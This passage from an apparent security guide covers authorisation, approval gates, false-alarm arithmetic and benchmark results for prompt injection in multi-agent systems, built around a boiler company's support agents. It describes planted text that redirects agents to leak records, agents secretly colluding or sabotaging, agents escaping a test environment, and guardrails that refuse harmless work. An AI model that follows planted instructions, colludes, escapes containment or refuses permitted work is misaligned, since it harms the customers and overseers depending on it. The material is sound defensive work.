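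A graph can also be wrong, so it helps to check a plan before running it. Nikolaou and colleagues do this for CaMeL's programs. Their software turns a program into a map of every state it could reach, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. For the boiler company, one rule might be:

A[¬send_email U owner_checked]

The rule requires that no email goes out on any path until the owner check has run. If the software finds a path that breaks the rule, it sends the path to the planner, which can correct the program before any tool runs. The method can also test that something eventually happens, for example that every ticket ends in a reply or reaches a person. Its map of loops includes some paths that could never occur, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

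A permitted route can still carry the wrong data. The outsider's second request has the value `own_details`, so its route includes the records agent, but the graph doesn't show whose record that agent should fetch. AuthGraph, the system of Wang, Li and Tian, adds a rule about where each important argument must come from. When an agent books a flight, the flight number must appear in the results of the flight search, so a number planted in a hotel listing fails the check. The boiler company compares the customer number with the ticket's owner for the same purpose.

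AuthGraph writes these rules using only the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside material. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 69% of tasks with AuthGraph and 48% with CaMeL, with similar security. AuthGraph does not protect against false data from the correct source, so a supplier could still lie about its stock.

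### Tasks whose route nobody can predict

Fixed routes suit work that follows a few patterns, but they do badly when an agent has to read something before it can know what to do next. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as needing to do this, compared with 5% of its office tasks. AuthGraph completed only 51% of tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work, though those tasks may also be harder in other ways.

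The boiler company would run into such cases too. For example, the supplier might reply that it no longer makes the pump and that the replacement depends on the boiler's serial number. The `part_fit` route has no step for finding a serial number, so the case would stop there.

Discontinued parts are common, so the company could add a branch for this reply. But each new branch gives an attacker another path to try, and a graph that allows every agent to call every other gives no protection. AuthGraph can instead extend its plan while a task is running, which helps with unexpected cases but lets what the agent has just read influence the route. The boiler company would be safer with a narrower extension, in which code allows one lookup of the ticket owner's own boiler and sends anything less predictable to a person.

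## Checking authority at the moment of action

The extra lookup for discontinued parts still ends at the customer database. Labels and fixed routes reduce the number of bad requests that reach it, but a tool gate (the code in front of a tool) must check whether the ticket justifies releasing the requested record.

### Why the decision belongs at the tool

Security engineers have long recommended checking every access when it happens, instead of approving a program once and trusting it from then on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies this principle to agents by treating a model's tool call as a proposal that separate code must approve. A valid credential shows that the call came from a known program, but not that the call fits the task.

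An earlier approval cannot replace this check. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. An agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone. The boiler company therefore checks both the lookup and the email.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to check authority, from code beside the model to the service that carries out the action. Checks nearest the resource are the hardest to bypass but have the least information about the task, so ordinary code has to send the ticket number with each lookup.

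### Whose rights an agent uses

An agent can act with its own rights or those of the person it works for, and either set can be too broad. The records agent's own rights cover every customer. In the ServiceNow case, the agents used an administrator's rights to open a ticket that the attacker could not read.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of delegation. Under full delegation, the agent can do anything the person can do. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, and conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as within one region. For most agent work, a sensible limit is the overlap of three sets of rights:

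permitted actions = user's rights ∩ agent's role ∩ task

At the boiler company, the user is whoever opened the ticket. Suppose the ticket reader reports a request for the customer's own details:

| | The outsider's ticket | A ticket from customer 2071 |
|---|---|---|
| User's rights | No customer record | Read record 2071 |
| Records agent's role | Read any record | Read any record |
| Task | Read the ticket owner's record | Read the ticket owner's record |
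| Overlap | Nothing | Read record 2071 |

This result depends on knowing who opened the ticket. If the web form accepts any email address, an outsider could type customer 2071's address and ask for an engineer's visit in that customer's name. The company should confirm the address before it grants a ticket any rights over an account.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns the overlap into a rule for chains of agents. A scope S has four parts: the resources R, the types of action A and the classes of data D that it permits, and a list X of forbidden combinations of actions. Two scopes combine as follows:

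S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

At each handoff, a gateway outside the model combines the sender's scope with the receiver's role. It then checks each action against a task description fixed at the start. A handoff can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but it can't do the reverse. For example, a prohibition might stop an agent from emailing an outsider after reading a confidential file, even though each action is allowed on its own.

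Under this rule, the boiler company's orchestrator cannot give the records agent the right to read customer records unless it has that right itself, even though it has no reason to read them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others, which would let the orchestrator pass on the right to read a record without being able to use it.

Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call into each run, as if the attacker had already deceived the model. The gateway cut the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed records or bookings.

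The protection depended on complete rules. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair of actions from the forbidden list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the benchmark's direct-harm attacks succeeded, because they needed only one permitted type of action with harmful arguments. For the lookup, comparing the customer number with the ticket's owner catches such arguments.

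Agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks also fell, by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

### Scoped, short-lived tokens

A token is a piece of data that a program presents with a request to show what it is allowed to do. Many online services use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf. An OAuth token can have a scope such as `email.send`, which permits sending email but does not limit the recipient or the purpose.

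Zhou and Zhang show how a correct policy can fail when the token issued under it is too broad. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records that limit but then issues a token with general permission to send mail. The mail service can check the token correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, every action that the token and the gate allow must also fall within the policy the user approved.

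If customer 2071 asks about an order, a narrower token for the lookup might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "on_behalf_of": "customer 2071",
  "agent": "records agent",
  "ticket": "5512",
  "action": "read",
  "record": "2071",
  "fields": ["orders"],
  "expires": "2026-12-05T10:05:00Z"
}
```

Ordinary code would work out the overlap, write these fields and sign them. For the outsider's ticket, it would not issue a token. Anyone who stole customer 2071's token could read that customer's orders for a few minutes. Tying the token to a key that only the records agent's software holds would make a stolen copy useless on its own.

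AGNTCY, which develops open identity software for agents, gives a similar example in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, but calls it illustrative. AGNTCY can already enforce rules about which tools an agent may call, but it does not yet issue tokens that tie permission to one task.

Some token formats let an agent narrow its rights before passing them on. The holder of a macaroon, for example, can add a restriction, such as a use limit or a recipient, but cannot remove an existing one. Surapani and colleagues describe the versions made specifically for agents as early proposals. These versions also require every tool to understand the restrictions.

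A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token, but a token can outlast its task. If the customer closes the ticket after one minute, the token above might remain valid for four more. The gate should therefore check that the ticket is still open. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also recommends cancelling tokens along the whole chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. However, cancelling a token doesn't recall an email already sent, and a supplier may still complete an order it has already received.

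Separate tokens can also combine to grant more authority than the user gave. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the main agent gives two other agents permission to buy one each. Both obey their limits, but together they buy two. A shared record prevents this if code checks the remaining quantity and reserves it in a single step.

Retries need a similar record. If the boiler company's order for a pump times out, the supplier may already have accepted it. An identifier would catch an exact repeat. But an agent might change the wording or try another tool, and the second request would look new. Until the supplier confirms what happened, the gate should count the pump as bought.

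### Requesting authorisation during an A2A task

Sometimes a task needs permission that nobody gave at the start. Suppose the boiler company asks the supplier's agent to order a replacement pump, and that agent needs approval for the price. A2A has a task state for this, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The A2A specification describes the process:

1. The supplier's agent moves the task into this state and explains what it needs.
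2. The orchestrator can reject the request, ask for a correction or find someone to approve it. An agent that is working for another agent can put its own task into the same state, so the request can travel up a chain until it reaches a person.
3. By default, the credential that represents the approval goes directly to the agent that asked for it, through a separate secure channel. The agents in between do not receive it.
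4. The supplier's agent continues the task.

Two companies can agree to send credentials inside A2A messages instead. The specification then recommends making each credential usable only by the agent that requested it, and encrypting any sensitive information.

A2A does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to cancel it. AGNTCY quotes a working draft that says agents should not treat the change of state as permission for anything. A credential for one step does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. The boiler company and its supplier would have to agree on these terms. For example, each approval could cover one order for one part at one price.

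A2A messages also have no field for the requested operation. A gate between the two companies would have to infer the operation from the message text, whereas an MCP request names the tool. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing rights, because otherwise a caller could gain authority by claiming it. Neither the extension nor a link between AGNTCY's approval system and the A2A task state exists yet.

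### Approving the exact action

An approval offers little protection if the agent writes the description that a person reads. A deceived agent could ask for approval to "order the pump" and then submit an order for ten. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) say that a useful approval must be impossible for a deceived agent to produce and must cover exactly the action that runs. European payment rules similarly tie a payer's approval code to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid.

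Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that works this way:

1. The agent submits a tool call, and the gateway stores it in a standard form and computes its hash.
2. The gateway builds an approval card from the stored call and displays it on the user's phone. The agent's explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs the hash together with a value that works only once.
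4. The gateway runs the stored call. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway refuses it.

The card for the pump should show the part, quantity, price and supplier. Surapani and colleagues would also show which sources influenced the request and let the person edit or narrow the request. The boiler company's card could put the boiler's year next to the customer's own words, so an employee could notice a pump that does not fit. The company could ask for approval only for orders, refunds and other actions that are costly or hard to undo, to avoid tiring employees with constant questions.

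In one test, the gateway replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo while the agent described the user's harmless request instead of the real action. 54% of the attacks succeeded when a simulated approver relied on the agent's description, and 3% succeeded when the approver checked the gateway's card against the task. However, an approver that trusted the agent's explanation on the card did no better than the one that relied on the agent's description. Removing the explanation cut the attack success rate for that approver to 5%.

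The researchers also used 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

No people took part, so these results do not measure how carefully a busy employee would read a card. Attacks that relied on repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in simulations with a tired approver. Using a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's computer.

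Some frameworks let an action change after it has been approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight frameworks for this, and four allowed it. A company should check for this before it relies on a framework's approval button.

### Message routes, signing authority and tool access

Some actions need approval from more than one person or program. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use the example of a $100 expense claim. An agent receives a message that someone has approved the claim, but the official record shows that nobody has. Zhu and colleagues separate three relations that system designs often mix together:

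| Relation | What it records | In the expense example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Which agents can send messages to each other | An agent forwards the approval message |
| Authorisation | Which groups of signers can approve an action | Any two of three managers can approve the payment |
| Execution | Which agents can request an action, and whether a gate checks the request | The payment agent asks the payment tool to pay |

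The agent that forwards the message needs no right to sign it, and the agent that requests the payment needs no right to approve it. The payment tool receives a proof, which is a set of signed approvals, and accepts it only if it passes this rule:

Verifyₓ(π) = Bindₓ(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ (Q ⊆ S(π) for some Q in 𝒬ₓ)

Here x is the action, π is the proof and S(π) is the set of people or programs whose signatures are genuine. Two signatures from the same signer count once. 𝒬ₓ lists the groups that can authorise the action. The rule has three conditions:

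- **Binding:** the signatures cover this claim, action, object, version and scope.
- **Freshness:** the proof is within its time limit.
- **Enough signers:** the signatures include every member of at least one qualified group.

The authority cut is the size of the smallest group of compromised signers that could authorise a false claim:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q in 𝒬ₓ

| Signing rule | Qualified groups | Authority cut |
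|---|---|---|
| One named signer | {A} | 1 |
| Two named signers | {A, B} | 2 |
| Any two of three | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 2 |

If any two of three signers can approve a payment, the company can still make payments when one signer is away. An attacker still needs two signers, but can choose any of the three pairs.

### Requests that the gate refused

Zhu and colleagues tested four models on artificial tasks. Each task had two versions with identical messages, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. The agent could not see the official record, so its choices showed how far it relied on the claim, not whether it could detect a lie.

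In the test of the gate, each model handled 240 false claims with invalid proofs:

| Model | Requested the protected action | Action took effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the code rejects every invalid proof. The experiment's main finding is that the requests varied widely between models. A company that relied on the model to reject bad proofs would have been fairly safe with the first two and badly exposed with the others. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model an up-to-date official record, and it chose a safe next step every time.

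The researchers also tested whether the message's route mattered. When the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, which they defined as at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When the agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results varied by model. This table compares two of the routes on the same 30 tasks, under one signing rule:

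| Model | Change in false claims acted on, same message | Change with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 points | −33.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 points | −16.7 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 points | +6.7 points |

Ten of the 27 comparisons in which agents could rewrite the message showed a large effect, but none of those effects appeared in three or more models. The study therefore gives no general reason to prefer one route. It supports passing on the original wording, since the large effects appeared only when agents could change it.

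Information about the sender also affected the models unevenly. In one study, signed messages from an agent with delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on false claims. The increase was about the same for true claims. In another study, a verified identity alone made no difference to Claude or Llama and stopped Nemotron from acting at all. The signatures changed how willing the models were to act but did not help them tell true claims from false ones.

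### False claims with valid signatures

The gate cannot stop a false claim if enough compromised signers approve it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks. No false claim led to an action when there were fewer compromised signers than the authority cut, but every false claim did when there were enough of them. Only Llama passed the pilot, which also tested whether models behaved as the researchers expected, so the result confirms how the mechanism works but does not predict how other models would behave.

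For the boiler company, a deceived agent with a signing key counts as a compromised signer. Suppose a refund needs signatures from the ticket reader and the orchestrator. The authority cut is nominally two, but the orchestrator relies on the ticket reader's summary, so one planted passage could deceive both. A better second signer would be an employee who checks the payment record, or code that compares the refund with the original order.

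The guarantee also requires that each signer has a separate key and that honest signers refuse claims they cannot support. The proof must cover the exact action, and an attacker must not control the code that checks it.

Above all, every request for the action must pass through the gate. Agents sometimes look for other paths even when their task is legitimate. AGNTCY cites the OpenAI evaluation in which agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The boiler company should keep the database password in the gate, where no agent can read it, so that a direct connection fails. Any other program with its own password, such as a reporting tool, needs a gate too or must lose its access to customer records.

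## Handling failed checks, testing and setting thresholds

When the gate refuses to release customer 2071's record, the outsider's ticket still contains a question about a pump. The boiler company has to decide beforehand what happens next, because agents left to choose may look for another way to get the record or abandon the ticket.

### Responses to a failed check

MAS-Guard has four responses, from allowing a message to blocking it. A company whose messages have fixed fields can be more precise:

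| Response | When it fits | Example at the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the message | No correction could make the request acceptable | The customer number does not match the ticket's owner |
| Remove a field | The receiver can do its job without it | A question to the supplier includes a phone number |
| Ask the sender for one repair | The form is wrong, but nothing suggests an attack | The boiler's year has five digits |
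| Hold for a person | The answer needs judgement | A classifier flags an angry but plausible complaint |
| Stop the task | An agent seems to be deceived | One ticket leads to requests for three other customers' records |

When code removes a field, it should note the removal in the message. Otherwise the next agent may assume that the customer never gave the information. Repairs should be limited to mistakes of form, because a deceived agent that gets a second try at a forbidden request may find a version that passes.

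A refusal need not end the whole task. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that reviewers counted 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects from guardrails for coding agents. In 55 runs, the agent also left harmless work undone that it could have finished, which the paper describes as the main remaining problem. Each of the boiler company's messages contains one request, so code can refuse the lookup and still answer the question about the pump.

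A check that catches a problem late leaves more to clean up. If only the email check notices customer 2071's record, it is already in the case file and perhaps with the supplier. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, distinguishes containing an attack from recovering from it. Recovery means tracing what the bad message changed, revoking any permissions that came from it, repairing stored data and confirming that the system is safe again. The boiler company would have to delete the case file entry, cancel the case's tokens and ask the supplier to delete its copy.

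### When to fail closed

Failing closed means refusing the action when a check fails or returns no verdict. The company should do this wherever an action exposes private data, spends money or is hard to undo. For example, if the ticket store is down, code cannot confirm who owns the ticket, so the lookup has to wait. A check on searches of the public parts catalogue could let requests through during a fault, as long as the system logs that the check did not run.

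Failing closed also gives an attacker a way to interrupt the service. If very long tickets make a classifier time out, an outsider could send hundreds of them. The company should reject overlong tickets before they reach the classifier and, when a check fails, hold only that ticket rather than the whole queue.

### Limits on retries

Chen and colleagues' signed-list system allowed one correction and then refused to act, which is a sensible default. Ordinary code should count corrections across the whole ticket, because if each message had its own allowance, the orchestrator could get another try by starting a new job.

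Retries multiply when agents call each other. If three agents in a chain each try the next call up to three times, the tool at the end could receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests from one job. Each retry can also give an attacker another chance to get past a filter.

### Error messages that reveal little

An agent that made a formatting mistake needs to know which field to correct. A short, fixed error message is enough:

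```json
{
  "status": "rejected",
  "code": "INVALID_FORMAT",
  "field": "boiler_year",
  "repairs_left": 1
}
```

The message leaves out the classifier's score, the threshold and the rule's wording, all of which could help an attacker improve the next attempt. Kachuee and colleagues did not publish their exact guardrail prompts because attackers could use a guardrail's feedback to develop stronger attacks.

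The error message also leaves out the rejected value. Programmers often quote a bad value in an error to make debugging easier. If that value contains a planted instruction, the error carries it back to the sending agent in a message from the company's own validator. An unknown field name can also contain an instruction, so the error should name a field only if the schema lists it.

The outsider should receive the same neutral reply whether customer 2071 exists or not. Staff can find the full reason in a restricted log.

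### How false alarms add up

Suppose a legitimate task passes through h checks, and each has an independent chance f of raising a false alarm. The chance that no check does so is (1 − f)ʰ, so the share of good tasks interrupted is:

1 − (1 − f)ʰ

| False-alarm rate per check | 5 checks | 12 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 11.4% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 46.0% | 78.5% |

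False alarms are rarely independent. An oddly worded ticket may trigger several checks at once, which concentrates the alarms in fewer tasks. If each of 12 checks has a 1% false alarm rate, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 1% to 12%. Measuring this share directly is better, as *DreamGuard* (2026) does by counting every safe run in which the guardrail intervened at least once.

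The count of false alarms should include more than outright refusals. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) pairs risky workflows with harmless counterparts and counts any unnecessary blocking, rewriting or escalation of a harmless one as a false alarm. For the boiler company, a genuine complaint that waits two days for an employee is a false alarm even if the customer eventually gets an answer.

False alarms can make an agent much less useful. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), one overly strict defence wrongly refused 22.2% of harmless tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical environment, found that task completion was closely linked to the false-alarm rate. Giving one guardrail a camera image as well as text cut its false alarms from 26.76% to 18.12% and raised task completion from 45.15% to 50.67%. But the image also made signs of danger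 less prominent, which let more attacks through.

### Setting the thresholds

The company can start from the share of good tasks it is willing to interrupt. If that share is 5% and the 12 checks are independent and equal, each may have a false-alarm rate of at most:

1 − 0.95^(1/12) = 0.43%

The checks do not all need the same false-alarm rate, however. Code that compares a customer number with the ticket's owner should almost never raise a false alarm if the records are correct. If nine of the 12 checks are of this kind, the other three can each have a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. Replacing a classifier with ordinary code where possible therefore lets the remaining classifiers be stricter.

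The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. A low threshold is acceptable if an alarm only causes code to remove an optional field. If every alarm goes to an employee, a low threshold wastes staff time on false alarms, because real attacks are usually rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tickets are attacks, and a classifier catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. Staff would receive 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones.

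The company should choose each threshold on one set of old tickets and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise the threshold may fit the quirks of the first set, and the measured error rates will be too low.

### Two checkers that share a model

If two independent checkers each miss 10% of attacks, both will miss only 1%. Two checkers that use the same model may fail on the same messages, so the second adds much less. When each misses a share m and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

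m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two checkers each have a miss rate (m) of 10% and their misses are independent, their joint miss rate is 1%. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises it to 5.5%. With perfect correlation it is 10%, and the second checker adds only delay and cost.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were still correlated between two different kinds of automated judge and across vendors.

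These studies covered tasks such as multiple-choice questions and grading, so they do not give the correlation for injection filters. The company can measure its own by running both checkers on the same labelled attacks and counting the attacks that both miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that models making the same consistent mistake do not contradict each other, so checking for agreement on unlabelled messages is not enough. The second checker is more likely to help if it uses different information from the first.

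### Delay and cost

*StepGuard* (2026) measured a guardrail model that checked every tool call on AgentDojo. Each check took about 0.6 seconds and generated 195.5 tokens. Tasks averaged 4.22 calls, so the checks added 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of total task time. Twelve checks in a row would take about 7.2 seconds, which is acceptable for an email reply but annoying in a live chat. Defences that rely less on language models, such as Paul and Nandy's, are much faster.

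Guardrails can differ widely in how much they slow tasks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tasks took 20.4 times as long with the slowest guardrail as they did without one. With another guardrail, they took 0.91 times as long. A guardrail can shorten the average by stopping tasks early, so a company should compare times only for tasks that were completed both with and without the guardrail.

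### A test plan for the boiler company

The company should test a separate copy of the application that contains no real customers.

1. **Add marked false records.** Each false customer has a name, phone number and order number that appear nowhere else. Code can then search every message, tool call, email and log for them. Some records should also contain a distinctive fact, such as an unusual repair, because an exact search would miss paraphrased data.
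2. **Place an attack at each boundary in turn.** The inventory provides the list: the ticket text, a customer's address field, the supplier's reply, the webhook, the queue and the case file. The testers should also replace the ticket reader's message with a forged one, to find out whether the later checks work after an agent has already been deceived.
3. **Run legitimate tasks beside the attacks.** Each attack needs a harmless twin. If the attack is a stranger's request for a false customer's record, the twin is the same request from that customer.
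4. **Switch off each check in turn.** The other checks stay on. If nothing changes, the check may be redundant, or the tests may contain nothing that it could catch.
5. **Test leaks that build up.** *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 144 cases, some of which contain facts that reveal a secret only in combination. For example, one question to the supplier might include a postcode and the next a rare boiler model, which together could identify a household.
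6. **Change the attacks after seeing the results.** Testers should rewrite failed attacks with the defences in mind.

For every run, the company should record the agent's request separately from its effect. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, two of the models often requested the protected action, but the gate blocked it every time. A company that counted only effects would not notice how much its safety depended on that one gate, and it would underestimate how well the gate worked if it counted only requests.

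The results should also distinguish correct completions from refusals, unfinished tasks and wrong answers, because an application that refused every ticket would have an attack success rate of zero. The company should measure how much legitimate work the agents finish during attacks, which Kachuee and colleagues left for future research.

"Attack success rate" needs an exact definition. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, of which 13 computed such a rate themselves, and found that the rates counted different events. They recommend stating the unit, such as a message or a whole run, and measuring how far each attack gets. For the outsider's ticket, the company could count the runs in which:

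- the ticket reader's message includes the forbidden request;
- the orchestrator assigns the lookup;
- the database releases the record;
- the record reaches the supplier or the outsider.

A low final rate could mean that the first check stopped nearly everything, or that the earlier checks let a lot through and only the last one kept the rate low. These counts show which happened.

Three published benchmarks offer ideas for attacks and measures, though none of them covers all the boiler company's boundaries.

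### ACIArena

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for attacks that spread from one agent to others. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem agent cascading injection. The benchmark's 1,356 cases pair 28 attacks with tasks in mathematics, programming, science and medicine. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its standing instructions or the messages between agents. They are designed to redirect the system, stop it from working or extract private data.

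An and colleagues ran six multi-agent systems with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model. One of them, CAMEL, looked very secure on medical tasks with GPT-4o-mini because no attempt to redirect it succeeded. But it completed only 7.3% of those tasks even without an attack, and they conclude that it may simply have been unable to carry out the planted instructions.

The benchmark also shows how a defence against one attack can help another. These are results for programming tasks in a system called MetaGPT:

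| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Redirection succeeded | Data extraction succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 79.4% | 60.4% |
| Repeat the original task | 51.1% | 10.0% | 71.6% |
| AGrail, an agent that checks for safety | 6.7% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 44.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

Repeating the task made data extraction attacks more successful, probably because they presented the leak as part of the task. ACI-Sentinel, the researchers' own defence, keeps only the parts of each message that the task needs. It did well here, but in another system, AgentVerse, it raised the success rate from 60.4% to 73.8% for attacks meant to prevent work. When the researchers adapted their redirection attacks to ACI-Sentinel, the attacks' success rate in a third system, AutoGen, rose from 6.7% to 36.7%.

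ACIArena measures success by the system's final response, so it could miss a record that reached the supplier but never appeared in the email to the customer. The models it tests are also old, although Kachuee and colleagues showed that these attacks still work on newer ones.

### TAMAS

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each application has four agents. The six kinds of attack include planted text in tool results, false claims of authority, and agents that sabotage the work or secretly cooperate. The researchers tested ten models in two frameworks.

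With GPT-4o, attacks that planted text in tool results succeeded in 8% of cases when an orchestrator assigned the work and in 50% when agents took turns in a fixed order. Each figure comes from only 50 cases.

TAMAS classifies each outcome as an immediate refusal, a refusal after starting, a failed attempt or a successful attack. When two GPT-4 agents secretly cooperated under an orchestrator, the attack succeeded in only 4% of cases. The system tried and failed in the other 96% and never refused, a weakness that the success rate alone would hide. At least one of the two agents used its harmful tool in 18% of cases.

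Low attack rates again came with poor performance in some set-ups. When agents took turns, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best safety score of the ten models but made only 17% of the tool calls that the harmless tasks required.

Kavathekar and colleagues tested no defences. Several of their attacks count as successful if an agent calls a harmful tool, so the benchmark measures harmful requests, not whether a gate would have allowed them. A language model judged the less clear-cut outcomes. Its labels matched human ones well for some attacks, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 75% for agents that contradicted each other.

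### OMNI-LEAK

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) provides the benchmark closest to the boiler company's application. An orchestrator directs one agent that searches an employee database and another that sends email. The database agent can read private records only when the user asking has permission. An attacker without that permission plants text in a public field and waits for a user who has it to ask an ordinary question that retrieves the text. The text is meant to make the agents fetch employees' social security numbers and email them to the attacker.

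The researchers ran each of five models 3,000 times, varying the attack, the user's question and the size of the database. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. These are the results for the medium-sized database:

| Model | Queries per leak, attacker knows the database layout | Queries per leak, layout unknown | Correct answers, without and with planted text (layout unknown) |
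|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 7 | 100% → 76.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 | 98% → 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 | 100% → 63.6% |
| o4-mini | No leaks | No leaks | 100% → 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | 100% → 95.2% |

Access control did not prevent the leaks, because the agents used the rights of the person who asked the question. Planted text made answers less accurate even when nothing leaked, so a drop in ordinary accuracy can be a warning sign.

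Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this set-up, but some attacks succeeded after the researchers removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into a public table. When the attacker knew the layout, data leaked about once every 9 to 12 queries. The boiler company should therefore test every way that data can leave, including through the case file.

Mixing models also exposed a weakness. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, data leaked about once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Claude never received the suspicious wording.

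On the smallest database, o4-mini leaked once in 500 attempts. If that is the true rate, another 500 attempts would have a 37% chance of producing no leaks. A tester would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Naik and colleagues point out that a company with 100 employees could reach 500 queries in five days.

Their strict definition of success leaves out partial failures, such as private data sent to the wrong address. They tested only 2025 models, without any defences. Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt and extended the benchmark for newer models. GPT-5.6-Terra and Muse-Glimmer-30B leaked almost nothing even without a guardrail. MAS-Guard reduced Grok-4.3's average exposure score from 16.3% to 0.1%, where 100% means the attacker received everything.

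### What to log

A useful log lets staff reconstruct how a request reached a tool. The entry for the refused lookup might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:02:14Z",
  "ticket": "5513",
  "message": "m-0187",
  "caused_by": ["m-0182"],
  "sender": "records agent",
  "receiver": "customer database",
  "requested": "read record",
  "check": "owner_match version 7",
  "verdict": "fail",
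  "response": "reject",
  "took_effect": false
}
```

The `caused_by` field links each message to earlier ones, so staff can trace the lookup to the ticket. In Yang and colleagues' audit, only one of the 20 evaluations that used full execution records explicitly reported such links. The links show a possible path but do not prove the cause, which staff can test by replaying the case without the suspect passage and comparing the results. For test runs, Yang and colleagues would also record the model, its settings, the state of the environment and the version of the program that scored the outcome.

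Logs can leak data. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns about stored reasoning and the identifiers that link requests across agents, which can reveal business activity through timing alone. The entry above therefore leaves out the customer number. If staff need to match customers across entries, code can store a keyed hash of the number. An ordinary hash would be easy to reverse because there are only 10,000 four-digit numbers. Agents should not read the logs, since a rejected ticket may still contain hostile text.

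### Signs that a check has decayed

A check can stop working after a change to a model, a message format or the kind of tickets that customers send. Several patterns in the log deserve investigation:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A check stops raising alarms | Code no longer calls it, or attackers have learned to avoid it |
| False alarms rise after an update | The new model writes differently from the old one |
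| More requests fall under "other" or need repair | The schema no longer fits what customers ask |
| More checks time out | Messages have grown longer, or someone is overloading the service |
| Staff approve nearly every held case | The threshold is too low, or staff have stopped reading |
| A tool acts without a matching verdict in the log | A request has found a route around the check |

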